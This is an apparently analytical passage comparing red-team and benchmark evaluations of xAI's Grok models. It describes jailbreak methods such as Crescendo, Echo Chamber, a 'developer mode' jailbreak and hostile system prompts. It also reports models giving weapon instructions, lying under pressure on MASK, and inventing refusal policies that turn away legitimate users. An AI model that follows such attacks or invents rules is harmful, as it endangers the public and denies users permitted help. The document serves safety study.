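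Holistic AI used only jailbreak prompts written in advance. NeuralTrust, a security company in Barcelona, fixed only the goals and let its researchers adapt their messages to Grok 4's replies. The researchers tried to get instructions for making a petrol bomb, methamphetamine and a toxin, three goals from the Microsoft paper that introduced Crescendo, a gradual attack. *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025) reports success two days after the launch, with rates of 67% for the petrol bomb, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for the toxin. SecurityWeek gave the same rates for the first two goals.

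The researchers combined Crescendo with Echo Chamber, a technique a NeuralTrust colleague had published the month before. In Echo Chamber, the attacker gets the model to agree with mild statements and elaborate on them, until the conversation is full of its own replies treating the topic as acceptable. If progress stalls, the attacker uses a few Crescendo steps to push the model further.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack* reports that the team's first attempt was too direct and triggered Grok 4's safeguards. The team succeeded only after making its messages subtler. The published rates may or may not include such early failures.

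NeuralTrust does not state the number of trials, but the percentages imply a minimum. If the researchers made the same number of attempts at each goal, they made at least 30 attempts at each, the smallest number that gives 67%, 50% and 30%. If the numbers differed, they could have made as few as three, two and ten attempts respectively. Twenty successes in 30 attempts would put the true rate for the petrol bomb somewhere between 47% and 83%, while two successes in three would be compatible with anything from 9% to 99%. The testers worked by hand over about two days, so they probably did not make many attempts.

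NeuralTrust used a stricter definition of success than Holistic AI had used for GPT-4.5, counting only step-by-step harmful output that matched the goal. Its finding that a skilled person could get such output from Grok 4 within a few messages is solid, even though there were only 15 attempts.

It is much weaker evidence of how Grok compares with other models. Pignati compares its rates with a 10% success rate against GPT-4o, but that GPT-4o was "hardened", whereas Grok 4 had no system prompt, and the page gives no source for the 10%. According to the same page, Microsoft's researchers succeeded ten times out of ten using Crescendo alone against GPT-4 and Claude 3. Those models were older, but the attack clearly did not work only on Grok.

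### Larger sets

Some security companies have used far more attacks. Promptfoo's *Grok 4 Security Report* (2025) covers over 1,600 probes in 39 categories, and Grok 4 passed an average of 28.2%. It passed none of a set of jailbreaks named after Pliny, and about 11% of the probes on child exploitation. Holistic AI tested the same model in the same month and judged 85% of its answers to overtly malicious requests safe. The two companies used different prompts and standards, and their scores differ too much for either to be quoted as *the* failure rate of Grok 4.

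Promptfoo's average also gives child exploitation the same weight as profanity. The totals in its report conflict, too. Grok 4 passes 50% of the probes on security and access control in one part but scores 77% in another.

Cisco, the network equipment company, ran a more careful comparison of 15 models from five companies, described in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026). It sent each model 2,006 single prompts and also attacked each one in conversations. Cisco tested Grok 4.1 Fast both with and without its optional reasoning step.

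| Model | Attack success, single prompts | Attack success, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

On single prompts, Grok without reasoning was about as vulnerable as Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. In multi-turn conversations, Grok was the most vulnerable of the 15 models and Nova was the least. A company that compared the two using only single-prompt tests would have missed this difference. Without reasoning, Grok did badly against all five families of multi-turn attack, including role-play and gradual escalation.

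Turning on reasoning halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. The 45-point drop is too large to be plausibly explained by chance. The totals work out to roughly 466 attacks per model, spread over about 97 conversations. Even if all the attacks within a conversation succeeded or failed together, which would make the sample much less informative, the margins of error would be about six points without reasoning and ten points with it. The result fits xAI's finding that Grok 4 refused more when it reasoned about a refusal policy, although Cisco tested the models without system prompts or filters, so Grok had no written policy to reason about. Even with reasoning, Grok 4.1 Fast had the third-highest rate of the 15.

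Cisco's researchers chose many prompts for their high success rate, so the percentages do not estimate how often Grok fails in normal use. Conley and Chang also took the success labels from existing data without rechecking them. These problems affect every model in the test, so they cast more doubt on the absolute figures than on the large differences between models. Cisco did not test Grok 4.20, which xAI had released by the time the report appeared in May 2026.

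### Testers who sell protection

Every company in this section sells a product or service that its findings could encourage readers to buy. Holistic AI recommended regular audits on its own platform as a remedy for Grok 3's weaknesses and ended by inviting readers to book a demonstration. SplxAI put an advertisement for its reports in the middle of its Grok 4 results. Pignati lists five ways of deploying AI, such as a public chatbot or an agent with tools, and recommends a NeuralTrust product for each. Cisco's researchers concluded that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model". Cisco sells such a perimeter, called AI Defense, and its findings feed into that product, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026).

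Without inventing results, a company can still act on this incentive by choosing which attacks to run, what counts as a failure and whether to publish at all. A dramatic number published soon after a launch gets the most attention. Holistic AI gave its Claude audit exclusively to Fortune and its GPT-4.5 audit first to Axios. Press coverage can also make a test look like a real-world incident. OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025) lists NeuralTrust's experiment in a database of AI incidents, although the researchers had attacked the model themselves.

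Marketing can also lower the standard of evidence. The October 2026 version of Pignati's page states that multi-turn attacks succeed in 92.78% of "enterprise test environments" and attributes the figure to NeuralTrust's own data. As SiliconANGLE notes, Cisco had earlier measured the same success rate against a single model, Mistral Large-2. It is more likely that someone at NeuralTrust copied the number and lost track of what it meant than that two unrelated studies arrived at the same figure to two decimal places.

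Security companies do not fail every model they test. Adversa found no working attack on three of the seven models it tested in February 2025, and Holistic AI gave Claude 3.7 a perfect score. A firm that only wanted to frighten customers would probably not have published either result. The companies also criticize models other than Grok. According to CyberScoop, SplxAI reported serious weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 within days of its release in August 2025.

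A commercial motive is a better reason to distrust the size of the failure rates than to dismiss Grok's poor ranking. A company can inflate failure rates by choosing harsh prompts, but Grok's rivals face the same prompts if the company uses one set for every model. Researchers with no protection to sell also found Grok well behind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports that on Stanford's run of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which a perfect score is 1, Grok 4 scored 0.40 and GPT-5 scored 0.98.

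## Grok through the API with and without a system prompt

Most of the companies that tested Grok 4 in July 2025 either left the system prompt empty or did not report its contents. SplxAI kept the model the same and changed only the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. It published the results on 14 July, five days after the launch. Its experiment is the best evidence from that month of how much Grok 4's caution depended on the system prompt, which API customers could leave out, rather than on the model itself.

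### Three levels of instruction

SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025) describes the three versions. In the first, Grok 4 received only the user's messages. In the second, the researchers added a short system prompt for a finance chatbot, with guardrails like those they thought an average software company would write. In the third, they ran that prompt through SplxAI's "Prompt Hardening" tool, which rewrites the instructions to resist attacks and adds canary traps, distinctive text that reveals a leak if it appears in an answer. The researchers used more than 1,000 attack scenarios and also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with no system prompt.

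The testers gave each version three scores out of 100, where higher is better. Security covers resisting hostile instructions and protecting restricted data, safety covers harmful content, and business alignment covers staying within a company's policies, brand and intended scope.

| Model and system prompt | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, none | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
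| GPT-4o, none | 33.78 | 18.04 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4, basic | 90.74 | 98.81 | 86.18 |
| Grok 4, hardened | 93.60 | 100.00 | 98.20 |

If these are simple pass rates, Grok 4 withstood about one safety attack in 240 with no system prompt, and all but about one in 84 with the basic prompt. One of the attacks that worked without a system prompt was a "developer mode" jailbreak that had been online for more than a year. On the researchers' third test run, the model responded to it with violent content and instructions for an improvised explosive.

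CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake* sums up the lesson for companies as "bring your own security". That is sensible advice for a bank that wants to stop its customers from misusing its chatbot, but it does nothing about someone who buys API access to get harmful answers, such as help with a weapon. That person will not write a careful system prompt first, so the row with no prompt is the one that matters for deliberate misuse.

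### What the experiment can support

Grok 4 and GPT-4o both scored 0.00 on business alignment, which is unsurprising because without a system prompt neither model had been told which business it was supposed to serve. The missing prompt may also have affected Grok 4's security score, since there were no confidential instructions to leak and none for a hostile user message to override. But GPT-4o scored 33.78 on security under the same conditions, so the gap between the two models is more informative than Grok 4's score alone.

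The finance prompt also makes the safety score harder to interpret. A chatbot told to discuss only finance can pass a test about explosives by refusing an off-topic question, whether or not it recognises the danger. SplxAI did not publish the prompt, so outsiders cannot tell whether the limit on topics or an explicit ban on harmful content was mainly responsible for the score. A developer of a general assistant could not restrict topics so tightly. The researchers also gave no results for harmless requests, so a prompt that made Grok refuse to help half of the bank's real customers could have earned the same 100 for safety.

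The hardened prompt's scores are the weakest part of the experiment. The company says the tool takes the attacks that succeeded, rewrites the prompt and tests again "until the model resists the original attacks". This procedure is meant to produce high scores on those attacks, so the scores are poor evidence of how well the prompt would work against new ones. The researchers could have hardened the prompt on one set of attacks and scored it on another.

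The tool added little to security, even in a test run by the company that sells it. If a third of the 1,000 attacks went to each category, chance could explain the rise in security from 90.74 to 93.60, but not the larger rise in business alignment. The company called the result "fully enterprise-ready", although about one in 16 security attacks still worked.

SplxAI compared Grok 4 with only one rival, GPT-4o, which first came out in May 2024. It named Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro among Grok 4's competitors but did not report testing them. CyberScoop wrote that Grok 4 lagged "some of its biggest competitors", but a test of one competitor can't show that. SplxAI also never gave GPT-4o a system prompt. GPT-4o failed 82% of the safety attacks without one, and it might have improved as much as Grok 4 did if it had been given one. The experiment therefore supports the claim that Grok 4 was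 much easier to attack than GPT-4o when neither had a system prompt, but not that Grok 4 needed one more than other models of its generation.

The main result holds despite these objections. Grok 4's safety score rose by 98 points when the researchers added a short system prompt. Restricting Grok to finance may account for much of the increase, but Grok still had to follow that restriction while the researchers tried to persuade it not to.

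### Why a short text had such a large effect

xAI's own account of Grok 4 points the same way: according to xAI, having the refusal policy in the system prompt "greatly reduces" the rate of harmful answers. The answer rates in the model card, at most 1% in the chat tests, describe Grok 4 with that text in place. The company did not publish the rate without it, which is the number an API customer with an empty system prompt would most want to know. SplxAI's first row is the nearest thing to it, though the attacks were different.

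xAI relied on the system prompt for more than ordinary crime. It had no input filter for nuclear or radiological weapons. It argued that governments restrict the relevant information and monitor the materials, and it named the system prompt as an additional layer of defence. Instructions in the system prompt were also its primary safeguard against deception and political bias.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) compares one of these behaviours, dishonesty, with and without an added instruction. Grok 4 Fast is a cheaper model that can answer with or without reasoning first. On MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to lie, it gave dishonest answers 47% of the time with reasoning and 63% without. When xAI added a few sentences asking it to be truthful, the rates fell to 21% and 54%. The instruction helped much more when the model could reason about it. This fits xAI's explanation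 that Grok refuses better because it works through the written policy, though MASK tests honesty rather than refusal to help with weapons.

xAI could have relied on training alone. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which covers a model for programmers, gives two reasons for keeping the text. It reduces the amount of training needed, and it makes the model much less likely to invent policies that do not exist. A model that has learned to refuse but cannot see the rules may make some up and turn away legitimate users. The text is cheap and effective, but the refusals that depend on it disappear when it does.

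### xAI's own text in API traffic

One remedy is for xAI to supply the safety policy itself, whatever the customer writes, and by 26 August 2025 it was doing so for at least one model. According to xAI, every production deployment of Grok Code Fast 1 starts with a fixed safety text, followed by the customer's system prompt. The company trained the model to rank the safety policy above the customer's instructions, and the customer's instructions above the user's messages. The Grok 4 Fast card, dated 19 September, describes the same arrangement and explicitly includes the API. An API customer who leaves the system prompt empty on these models still gets xAI's policy.

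The situation is less clear for Grok 4 itself. Its card reports near-zero answer rates for the API version, even when the attack was in the system message. Those rates describe what customers received only if xAI was adding its policy to their traffic by then, which xAI does not explicitly say. xAI probably was not doing so in July, or not effectively, because a model given a policy and a jailbreak warning would be unlikely to fail more than 99% of SplxAI's attacks.

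In late August, the AI Lab Watch blogger saw that Grok 4 had stopped answering a plain request about nerve agents. This is consistent with a new system prompt, but the word-triggered filter that appeared at the same time could explain most of the change.

The company has published less about system prompts in the API for its 2026 models. SpaceXAI lists system prompts among Grok 4.5's safeguards and says they focus especially on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its card for Grok 4.6 uses nearly the same wording, and neither description mentions a fixed text at the start of API conversations. The absence of such a text would matter less than it did in July 2025, because xAI has since trained newer models on examples of reasoning about the policy.

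The company's published prompts do not settle the matter. According to Willison, co-founder Igor Babuschkin said in February 2025 that xAI did not protect its system prompts because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. The commitment in the model cards, however, covers only consumer products, and SpaceXAI describes its GitHub collection as prompts for the chat assistant and the Grok bot on X. Even for those products, the record has been incomplete. Willison found that when xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, it blamed a line that appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts.

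Unofficial copies supply some of the missing information, but they may be inaccurate or out of date. *Grok API*, a page on a documentation site, lists five short rules that it presents as xAI's policy for API traffic. The first is not to help people who are clearly trying to commit crimes. The page is undated, and Grok 3 is the only model it names as covered.

*Safety Instructions* (pre63, 2025) contains a longer text that appears to come from a consumer version of Grok 4, since it refers to apps and subscriptions. The text warns against several kinds of jailbreak, including the "developer mode" kind that had worked for SplxAI. Its list of twelve prohibited activities matches the one in xAI's cards nearly word for word, which makes the copy believable, although anyone could have borrowed the list once the cards were public.

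Neither list includes suicide, which may explain the gap noted in Grok's visible reasoning during LBC's test. A request that got past xAI's self-harm filter would have been handled under a policy that did not mention suicide.

The fixed text that xAI adds also changes what "no system prompt" means in a test. In July 2025 it probably meant that the model saw only the user's message. On a model with the fixed text, it means that the tester added nothing to xAI's instructions. Cisco reported testing Grok 4.1 Fast without system prompts. If xAI also used a fixed text for that model, and Cisco tested it through xAI's API, Grok may still have had a written policy to reason about. Its high failure rate would then be evidence of weakness in the text as well as the training.

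Microsoft's evaluations give another reason to doubt how much the safety text achieves. In *Grok Code Fast 1*, a catalogue page for its cloud service, Microsoft reports that the model was less safe than others it had evaluated and offered in the same way, with a higher risk of successful jailbreaks. xAI ships this model with the safety text, but Microsoft does not specify whether its tests included it.

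Microsoft's *Grok-4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning* reports a similar finding for a later model and requires customers to add their own safety message. It also warns that the model may produce kinds of harm that Microsoft's content filter does not cover.

### When the system prompt is the attack

A model that follows its system prompt closely is safer when the prompt is careful and more dangerous when it is malicious. SplxAI tested careful system prompts but not malicious ones. xAI published figures on malicious prompts in its model card for Grok 4.20 in April 2026.

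The figures come from an automated audit. xAI's staff wrote starting scenarios by hand, and a tool built on Petri, an open-source program for automated audits, developed them into detailed situations that pressured Grok to misbehave. The audit measured how often each model cooperated with misuse in ordinary chat, when working as an agent, and when the system prompt encouraged the misuse.

| Rate of cooperation with misuse | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
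|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Agent | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| With a system prompt that encourages misuse | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

xAI describes the increase for Grok 4.20 as a side effect of better instruction-following. The rest of the table supports this. The hostile system prompt did not make Grok 4 or Grok 4.1 any more cooperative than they already were. Grok 4.20 was the most cautious of the three in chat, yet a hostile prompt took it to almost one case in three.

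xAI did not publish the number of scenarios, and it matters here. With 100 scenarios for each model, chance would rarely double the rate from 0.16 to 0.32. With 30, it quite easily could.

On the same card, Grok 4.20 has a violation rate of 0.00 for jailbreaks in the system message. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. The 0.00 comes from fixed jailbreak templates, each combined with a single request that breaks the policy. The audit used longer, more realistic situations, in which a harmful request may look like part of a job that the operator has legitimately set up. A model that refuses stock jailbreaks can still comply with a request like that.

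The 0.32 rate could still overstate the risk to the public. xAI does not specify whether the hostile prompt followed its own safety text or replaced it. If the audit replaced the safety text, it tested a situation that only someone inside xAI could create, because API customers cannot remove fixed text that the company inserts. If the safety text was present, the model failed in about a third of these scenarios to put xAI's policy above the customer's instructions, as xAI had taught its earlier models to do.

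The later cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 do not repeat the audit or show whether the company fixed this. SpaceXAI's jailbreak test of Grok 4.5 included attacks in the system message, but the company gave only one overall rate, so a weakness to hostile system prompts might not show in the average. For Grok 4.6, it described single messages, longer conversations and drawn-out attacks, but did not mention the system message.

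### Reconciling the results from July 2025

In the same month, testers who had run very different tests on Grok 4 reported that it resisted almost nothing, that it handled most malicious requests safely, and that it would explain nerve agents to anyone who asked.

| Tester | System prompt | What the tester sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplxAI | None | Attacks, over 1,000 in all | 0.42% on safety |
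| SplxAI | Basic, for finance | The same attacks | 98.81% on safety |
| Holistic AI | Not stated | 100 jailbreaks | 10% safe |
| Holistic AI | Not stated | 200 requests without jailbreaks | 85% and 89% safe |
| NeuralTrust | None | Gradual multi-turn attacks | 30–67% of attacks worked |
| Eleventh Hour (LessWrong) | Probably xAI's own | Near-direct requests | Grok complied on every topic |

SplxAI's 0.42% and Holistic AI's 85–89% differ mostly because of the type of request. SplxAI was attacking the model, while the two Holistic AI sets that produced the 85–89% contained no jailbreaks. When Holistic AI used jailbreaks on the same model by the same route, the share of safe answers dropped to 10%, which is the figure to compare with SplxAI's and is not far from it.

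The system prompt probably explains little of the gap between the two companies' results. SplxAI's basic prompt stopped nearly every safety attack, so if Holistic AI had used a similar one, more than 10% of the answers to its jailbreaks should have been safe. Holistic AI most likely left the system prompt empty too.

If so, Grok 4 without a system prompt behaved acceptably on most openly malicious requests, and some refusal training was at work. This fits NeuralTrust's test, which also used no system prompt and in which the first attempt failed because it was too direct. SplxAI's lead researcher, Dorian Granoša, wrote that a single sentence could pull Grok into forbidden territory "with no resistance at all". His claim conflicts with what the other two companies found when they gave Grok 4 plain requests without a system prompt, though it may be true of a sentence with a trick in it.

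The LessWrong results are harder to fit in. Suppose Eleventh Hour made seven requests and Grok answered each with the 15% probability that Holistic AI measured for openly malicious ones. The chance of seven answers in a row would be

0.15^7 ≈ 0.0000017

or less than two in a million. Luck is not the explanation. The topics may be. Holistic AI's malicious requests were about hate speech, violence and fraud, whereas most of Eleventh Hour's were about weapons, drugs and suicide. xAI could have trained Grok 4 to refuse the first group and neglected the second. The wording probably mattered too, because a model that looks for clear criminal intent may accept even a feeble claim of educational purpose.

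The product was probably different as well. Grok searched X during one of Eleventh Hour's tests and displayed summaries of its reasoning, which suggests the consumer version. xAI writes the system prompt for that version, so SplxAI's results suggest Grok should have been more careful, which makes the result more surprising. Most likely, the prompt did not yet contain an effective refusal policy in early July, since a prompt that covers only search tools and tone gives a model no reason to refuse a question about nerve agents.

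xAI was certainly editing the consumer prompts at the time. Willison (2025) recorded changes in mid-July, but they concerned Grok's identity and its habit of looking up Musk's opinions, and he does not report any about weapons.

The test dates explain little else, since Eleventh Hour, NeuralTrust and SplxAI all finished within five days of the launch and Holistic AI tested in the same month. All four tested weeks before xAI published the model card, so they may have tested before its filters for chemical and biological weapons were in place.

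Promptfoo's July test of Grok 4 does not settle the question because Promptfoo does not report whether it used a system prompt. The average pass rate of 28.2% falls between the extremes, as one would expect from a mixture of plain requests and attacks. Promptfoo may have used a system prompt, since Grok 4 passed 53% of the probes that tried to divert it from its purpose, and a model with no instructions has no purpose to be diverted from. SplxAI's models without a system prompt scored zero on the comparable measure. If Promptfoo did give Grok a role, the low average shows that a system prompt is not much use unless it addresses safety. If it did not, the 53% is about as meaningless as SplxAI's zeros.

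SplxAI's attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, compared with 90% for Holistic AI's jailbreaks and 30–67% for NeuralTrust's multi-turn conversations. The difference between SplxAI and Holistic AI is too large to be chance if each of SplxAI's categories had a few hundred attacks. SplxAI may have used better attacks or a stricter definition of a safe answer, but the difference remains unexplained because the company has published neither its attacks nor its scoring rules. Sending Holistic AI's 200 plain requests once with an empty system prompt and once with a short refusal policy could have cleared up much of the remaining uncertainty, but none of these testers reported doing that while Grok 4 was still in its July form.

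## Studies that put Grok and its rivals through the same benchmarks

The July 2025 results for Grok 4 are hard to reconcile because the testers used different requests and standards. Several research teams have since largely avoided this problem by sending the same requests to Grok and its rivals and grading all the answers the same way.

The broadest comparison of this kind is *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai and three partner institutions. They tested Grok 4.1 Fast alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8.

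### Four language tests

The benchmark test used five public sets of prompts. Three were ALERT (general red-teaming), Flames (difficult prompts in Chinese), and BBQ (tests for social bias). From each of these, the researchers removed prompts that were easy for an open Qwen model and drew 100 from the rest. They did not filter the other two, SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT, which consist of unsafe or forbidden instructions. BBQ is multiple choice, so the correct option counted as safe. Qwen3Guard, a model built to classify text, graded everything else. It could mark an answer safe if the tested model refused or if the answer contained nothing harmful.

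For the attack test, the researchers applied 30 published jailbreaks to each of 100 harmful requests. The jailbreaks included personas, ciphers, requests disguised as code and long conversations run by other AI models. The main score is the share of responses that Qwen3Guard classified as safe.

The multilingual test measured something quite different. Each model acted as a moderator and labelled prompts and responses in 18 languages as safe or unsafe. Its score is a standard measure of accuracy for this kind of task:

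F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged texts that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the model flagged. A model could flag unsafe texts very accurately and still give weapons instructions, so this score is not evidence about refusals.

The compliance test was based on a risk framework from NIST (the US standards agency), the EU's AI Act, and Singapore's principles for AI in finance. AI agents split each document into small rules and wrote questions to test whether models followed them. Some questions were open-ended requests or jailbreak-style rewrites, and others were multiple choice or true-or-false.

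| Model | Benchmarks | Under attack | Multilingual judging | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.59 | 54.26 | 77.50 | 90.22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.06 | 41.17 | 67.00 | 73.54 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.09 | 31.43 | 51.75 | 64.58 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.19 | 33.42 | 64.00 | 77.11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.60 | 46.39 | 61.75 | 45.97 |

All scores are percentages, and higher is better. Grok's multilingual score is recalculated from the detailed results because the figure in the study's summary is wrong.

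### Checking the verdict against the numbers

Ma and colleagues' conclusion that Grok "ranks last or near-last across all dimensions" holds for the benchmarks and for compliance, but not for performance under attack. On that test, Grok came second of the five models, about eight points behind GPT-5.2 and five ahead of Gemini. A later passage in the same paper more accurately puts Grok and Gemini in a "middle tier" on this test.

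The conclusion about Grok's multilingual safety is based on an error. The summary lists 45.97% as Grok's score for both multilingual safety and compliance, but only the compliance figure is correct. Grok scored 22.71% on the NIST compliance questions, 54.04% on the EU ones and 61.17% on Singapore's, which average 45.97%. Its four multilingual scores were 0.82, 0.70, 0.54 and 0.41, which average 61.75%. Someone probably copied the compliance figure into the wrong place. The summary also ranks Doubao fifth in multilingual safety with 51.75%, which is inconsistent with a score of 45.97% for Grok. Grok was fourth overall in multilingual safety and second on one of the four parts, judging responses against regional rules.

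In the paper's attack results, all five models have a higher refusal rate than safe rate. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 80.76% of the time but was safe only 54.26% of the time. If both figures are right, more than a quarter of its responses were refusals that still contained something unsafe. A model can decline and then answer anyway, but this seems very common here, and the researchers may have swapped the two columns. If they did, Grok's safe rate under attack would be 66.69% instead of 46.39%, and it would still rank second.

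The paper also counts the requests, out of 100, on which a model withstood all 30 jailbreaks. The count was six for GPT-5.2, four for Grok, two for Gemini and zero for the Chinese models. These counts are too small to rank the models, but a persistent attacker could get any of them to comply with almost any of the requests. On their project page, Ma and colleagues instead give 82% for GPT-5.2 and 12% for Doubao, while Grok's figure is still 4%, which they describe as a catastrophic collapse. The 82% is hard to believe, because a model that withstood all 30 attacks on 82 requests would be safe in at least 82% of its responses, and both of the paper's rates for GPT-5.2 are lower.

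Grok's compliance score also calls for caution. The other four models' scores fit tests of 109, 135 and 70 questions, but none of Grok's three scores is possible with those totals. The researchers probably gave Grok a different number of questions or calculated its scores in another way. Its 22.71% on the NIST questions, 50 points below the next model, may partly reflect this difference in method. The test is also an odd measure of safety. Qwen3-VL failed a question on the AI Act for writing a memo in favour of live facial recognition at public events, although the Act restricts that kind of surveillance, not arguments for it.

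### How far Grok trails on ordinary harmful requests

The benchmark result is much stronger evidence against Grok. Of the five sets, SORRY-Bench is the closest to plain harmful requests. Grok answered 60.68% of its 440 prompts safely, with a margin of error of about five points. Gemini, the next lowest model, scored 87.95%.

The overall average understates the gap between Grok and the other models because it includes BBQ, a multiple-choice test of bias that has little to do with refusing dangerous requests. Qwen3-VL scored only 45% on BBQ, which pulled its average down towards Grok's. Without BBQ, Grok averages 65.8% and the next lowest model, Doubao, averages 84.9%.

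The StrongREJECT results are weaker evidence than they seem. Ma and colleagues list 331 tested prompts, but the full set has only 313, and the published scores fit neither number, though all are consistent with 60 prompts. If the researchers used 60, Grok's 58.33% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 46% to 70%, which is still far below GPT-5.2's 96.67%. At least some of the prompts also used a role-play jailbreak, so the test was not limited to plain requests.

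"Unsafe" was again a broad label. One of GPT-5.2's failures was a set of polite excuses for a user who wanted to avoid lunch with an overweight colleague. The same grader scored every model, so the broad label doesn't explain why Grok came last, but Grok's 66.60% doesn't mean that a third of its answers could help someone hurt people. Some of Grok's deficit may also come from xAI's policy of telling it to refuse when criminal intent is clear, because a benchmark of "potentially unsafe" instructions probably includes many that xAI would be content for Grok to answer.

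The paper does not report whether Grok 4.1 Fast had a system prompt or whether its reasoning was switched on, and both facts would matter a great deal for Grok. An appendix titled "Grok 4 Fast Prompt Template" contains the instructions the researchers gave Grok 4 Fast for grading pictures from two image generators, and is unrelated to how they tested Grok 4.1 Fast.

Ma and colleagues report one weakness specific to Grok. Under one attack, it was safe 97% of the time in English and 3% of the time in Chinese. The paper does not clearly identify the attack or give the rivals' figures, so other models may have the same weakness. Still, the 94-point gap suggests that some of Grok's safeguards depended on the language of the request. The multilingual test could not have detected this because Grok only had to judge other people's text.

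The results with images were similar to the benchmark results. Grok scored 67.97% on harmful prompts that combined pictures and text, the lowest of the five models, and did worst on memes. On jailbreaks with images it scored 68.34%, ahead of Doubao but far behind GPT-5.2's 97.24%. The researchers took the slightly higher score under attack as a sign of "shallow guardrail behavior". The two tests used different prompts, though, so a difference of less than half a point is not evidence of this.

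### Refusing harmless requests

Unlike Ma and colleagues, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) at the Qatar Computing Research Institute measured how often models refused harmless requests. In *aiXamine*, they ran 46 tests on 121 models, including three generations of Grok. They used the companies' APIs and left the providers' content filters on, so their scores reflect the filters as well as the models' training.

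Three of their scores are relevant here. Safety alignment measures how a model handles harmful requests from public datasets. Jailbreak robustness measures how well it resists three kinds of attack: manipulative instructions, requests in code or cipher, and an attacking model that keeps rewriting its prompt. A higher over-refusal score means that a model refuses fewer harmless requests.

| Model | Safety alignment | Jailbreak robustness | Over-refusal (higher is better) |
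|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5 | 95.6 | 90.2 | 87.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 88.0 | 78.1 | 88.2 |
| Grok 4 | 97.0 | 73.2 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5 | 51.4 | 94.4 |
| Grok 3 | 94.0 | 47.4 | 94.4 |

Grok 3 had the worst jailbreak score of the 20 models with the highest overall scores, which fits what the security companies found in February 2025. Grok 4 did much better, scoring 73.2. That score is hard to reconcile with SplxAI's finding that Grok 4 resisted almost no attacks without a system prompt, unless xAI's later changes explain the difference. Deniz and colleagues published 13 months after SplxAI, and by then the API had filters and probably a fixed safety text.

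On plain harmful requests, Grok 4 matched Claude 4.5, but Grok 4.1 fell nine points behind both. xAI's own audit of misuse in ordinary chat showed a similar decline. Grok 4.1 therefore seems to handle plain harmful requests worse than Grok 4, even though it resisted jailbreaks slightly better.

The gap between Grok 4.1 and the leaders is much smaller in the Qatar team's results than in the Fudan study. Most models score above 85 on the Qatar team's safety alignment tests, which leaves little room for differences, whereas the Fudan researchers removed easy prompts from part of their set. The filters may also have contributed. The two teams may have tested different products, since one names Grok 4.1 and the other Grok 4.1 Fast.

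Across all the models, Deniz and colleagues found that those with better jailbreak resistance tended to refuse more harmless requests (a correlation of −0.39). But GPT-5 has almost the same over-refusal score as Grok 4.1 and is 12 points better on jailbreaks and nearly eight on plain harmful requests. This counts against any argument by xAI that making Grok more helpful weakened its safeguards. That argument would fit Gemini 3 better, since it was easier to jailbreak than Grok 4.1 but refused fewer harmless requests.

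In an older comparison, *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) ran a range of jailbreaks on several models and found that most held up about equally well on political and pornographic content, while Grok 3 and GPT-4.1 mini did worse on cybersecurity. xAI later decided that Grok 4 needed no input filter for hacking. If Grok 3's weakness carried over to Grok 4, hacking was a poor choice of subject to leave without a filter.

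### Cisco's attacks and the role of reasoning

Cisco's comparison of 15 closed models used only adversarial prompts, so it doesn't show how the models respond to plain requests. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning came last in multi-turn conversations but not on single prompts, where Conley and Chang found that two older Amazon models, Nova Lite and Nova Micro, failed nearly twice as often.

Grok without reasoning did badly against all the multi-turn methods, so a patch for one of them would have left most of the problem in place. Averaged over all 15 models, role-play had the highest success rate, at about 30%, and gradual escalation the lowest, at 20%.

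Three of the models Cisco tested were also in the Fudan study, so the two sets of results can be roughly compared. In Cisco's multi-turn test, attacks succeeded 23.5% of the time against GPT-5.2, 43.5% against Grok with reasoning, and 73.4% against Gemini 3 Pro, which is the order the Fudan researchers found. Grok without reasoning came last, at 88.3%. This may be weak evidence that the Fudan team had reasoning switched on, but most of their 30 jailbreaks were not multi-turn attacks, and on Cisco's single prompts Gemini did better than Grok in either mode.

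FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a study of how much work it takes to jailbreak a model reliably, notes that more reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak. Comparing Grok without reasoning to rivals with it would therefore exaggerate Grok's weakness.

### The F5 Labs index

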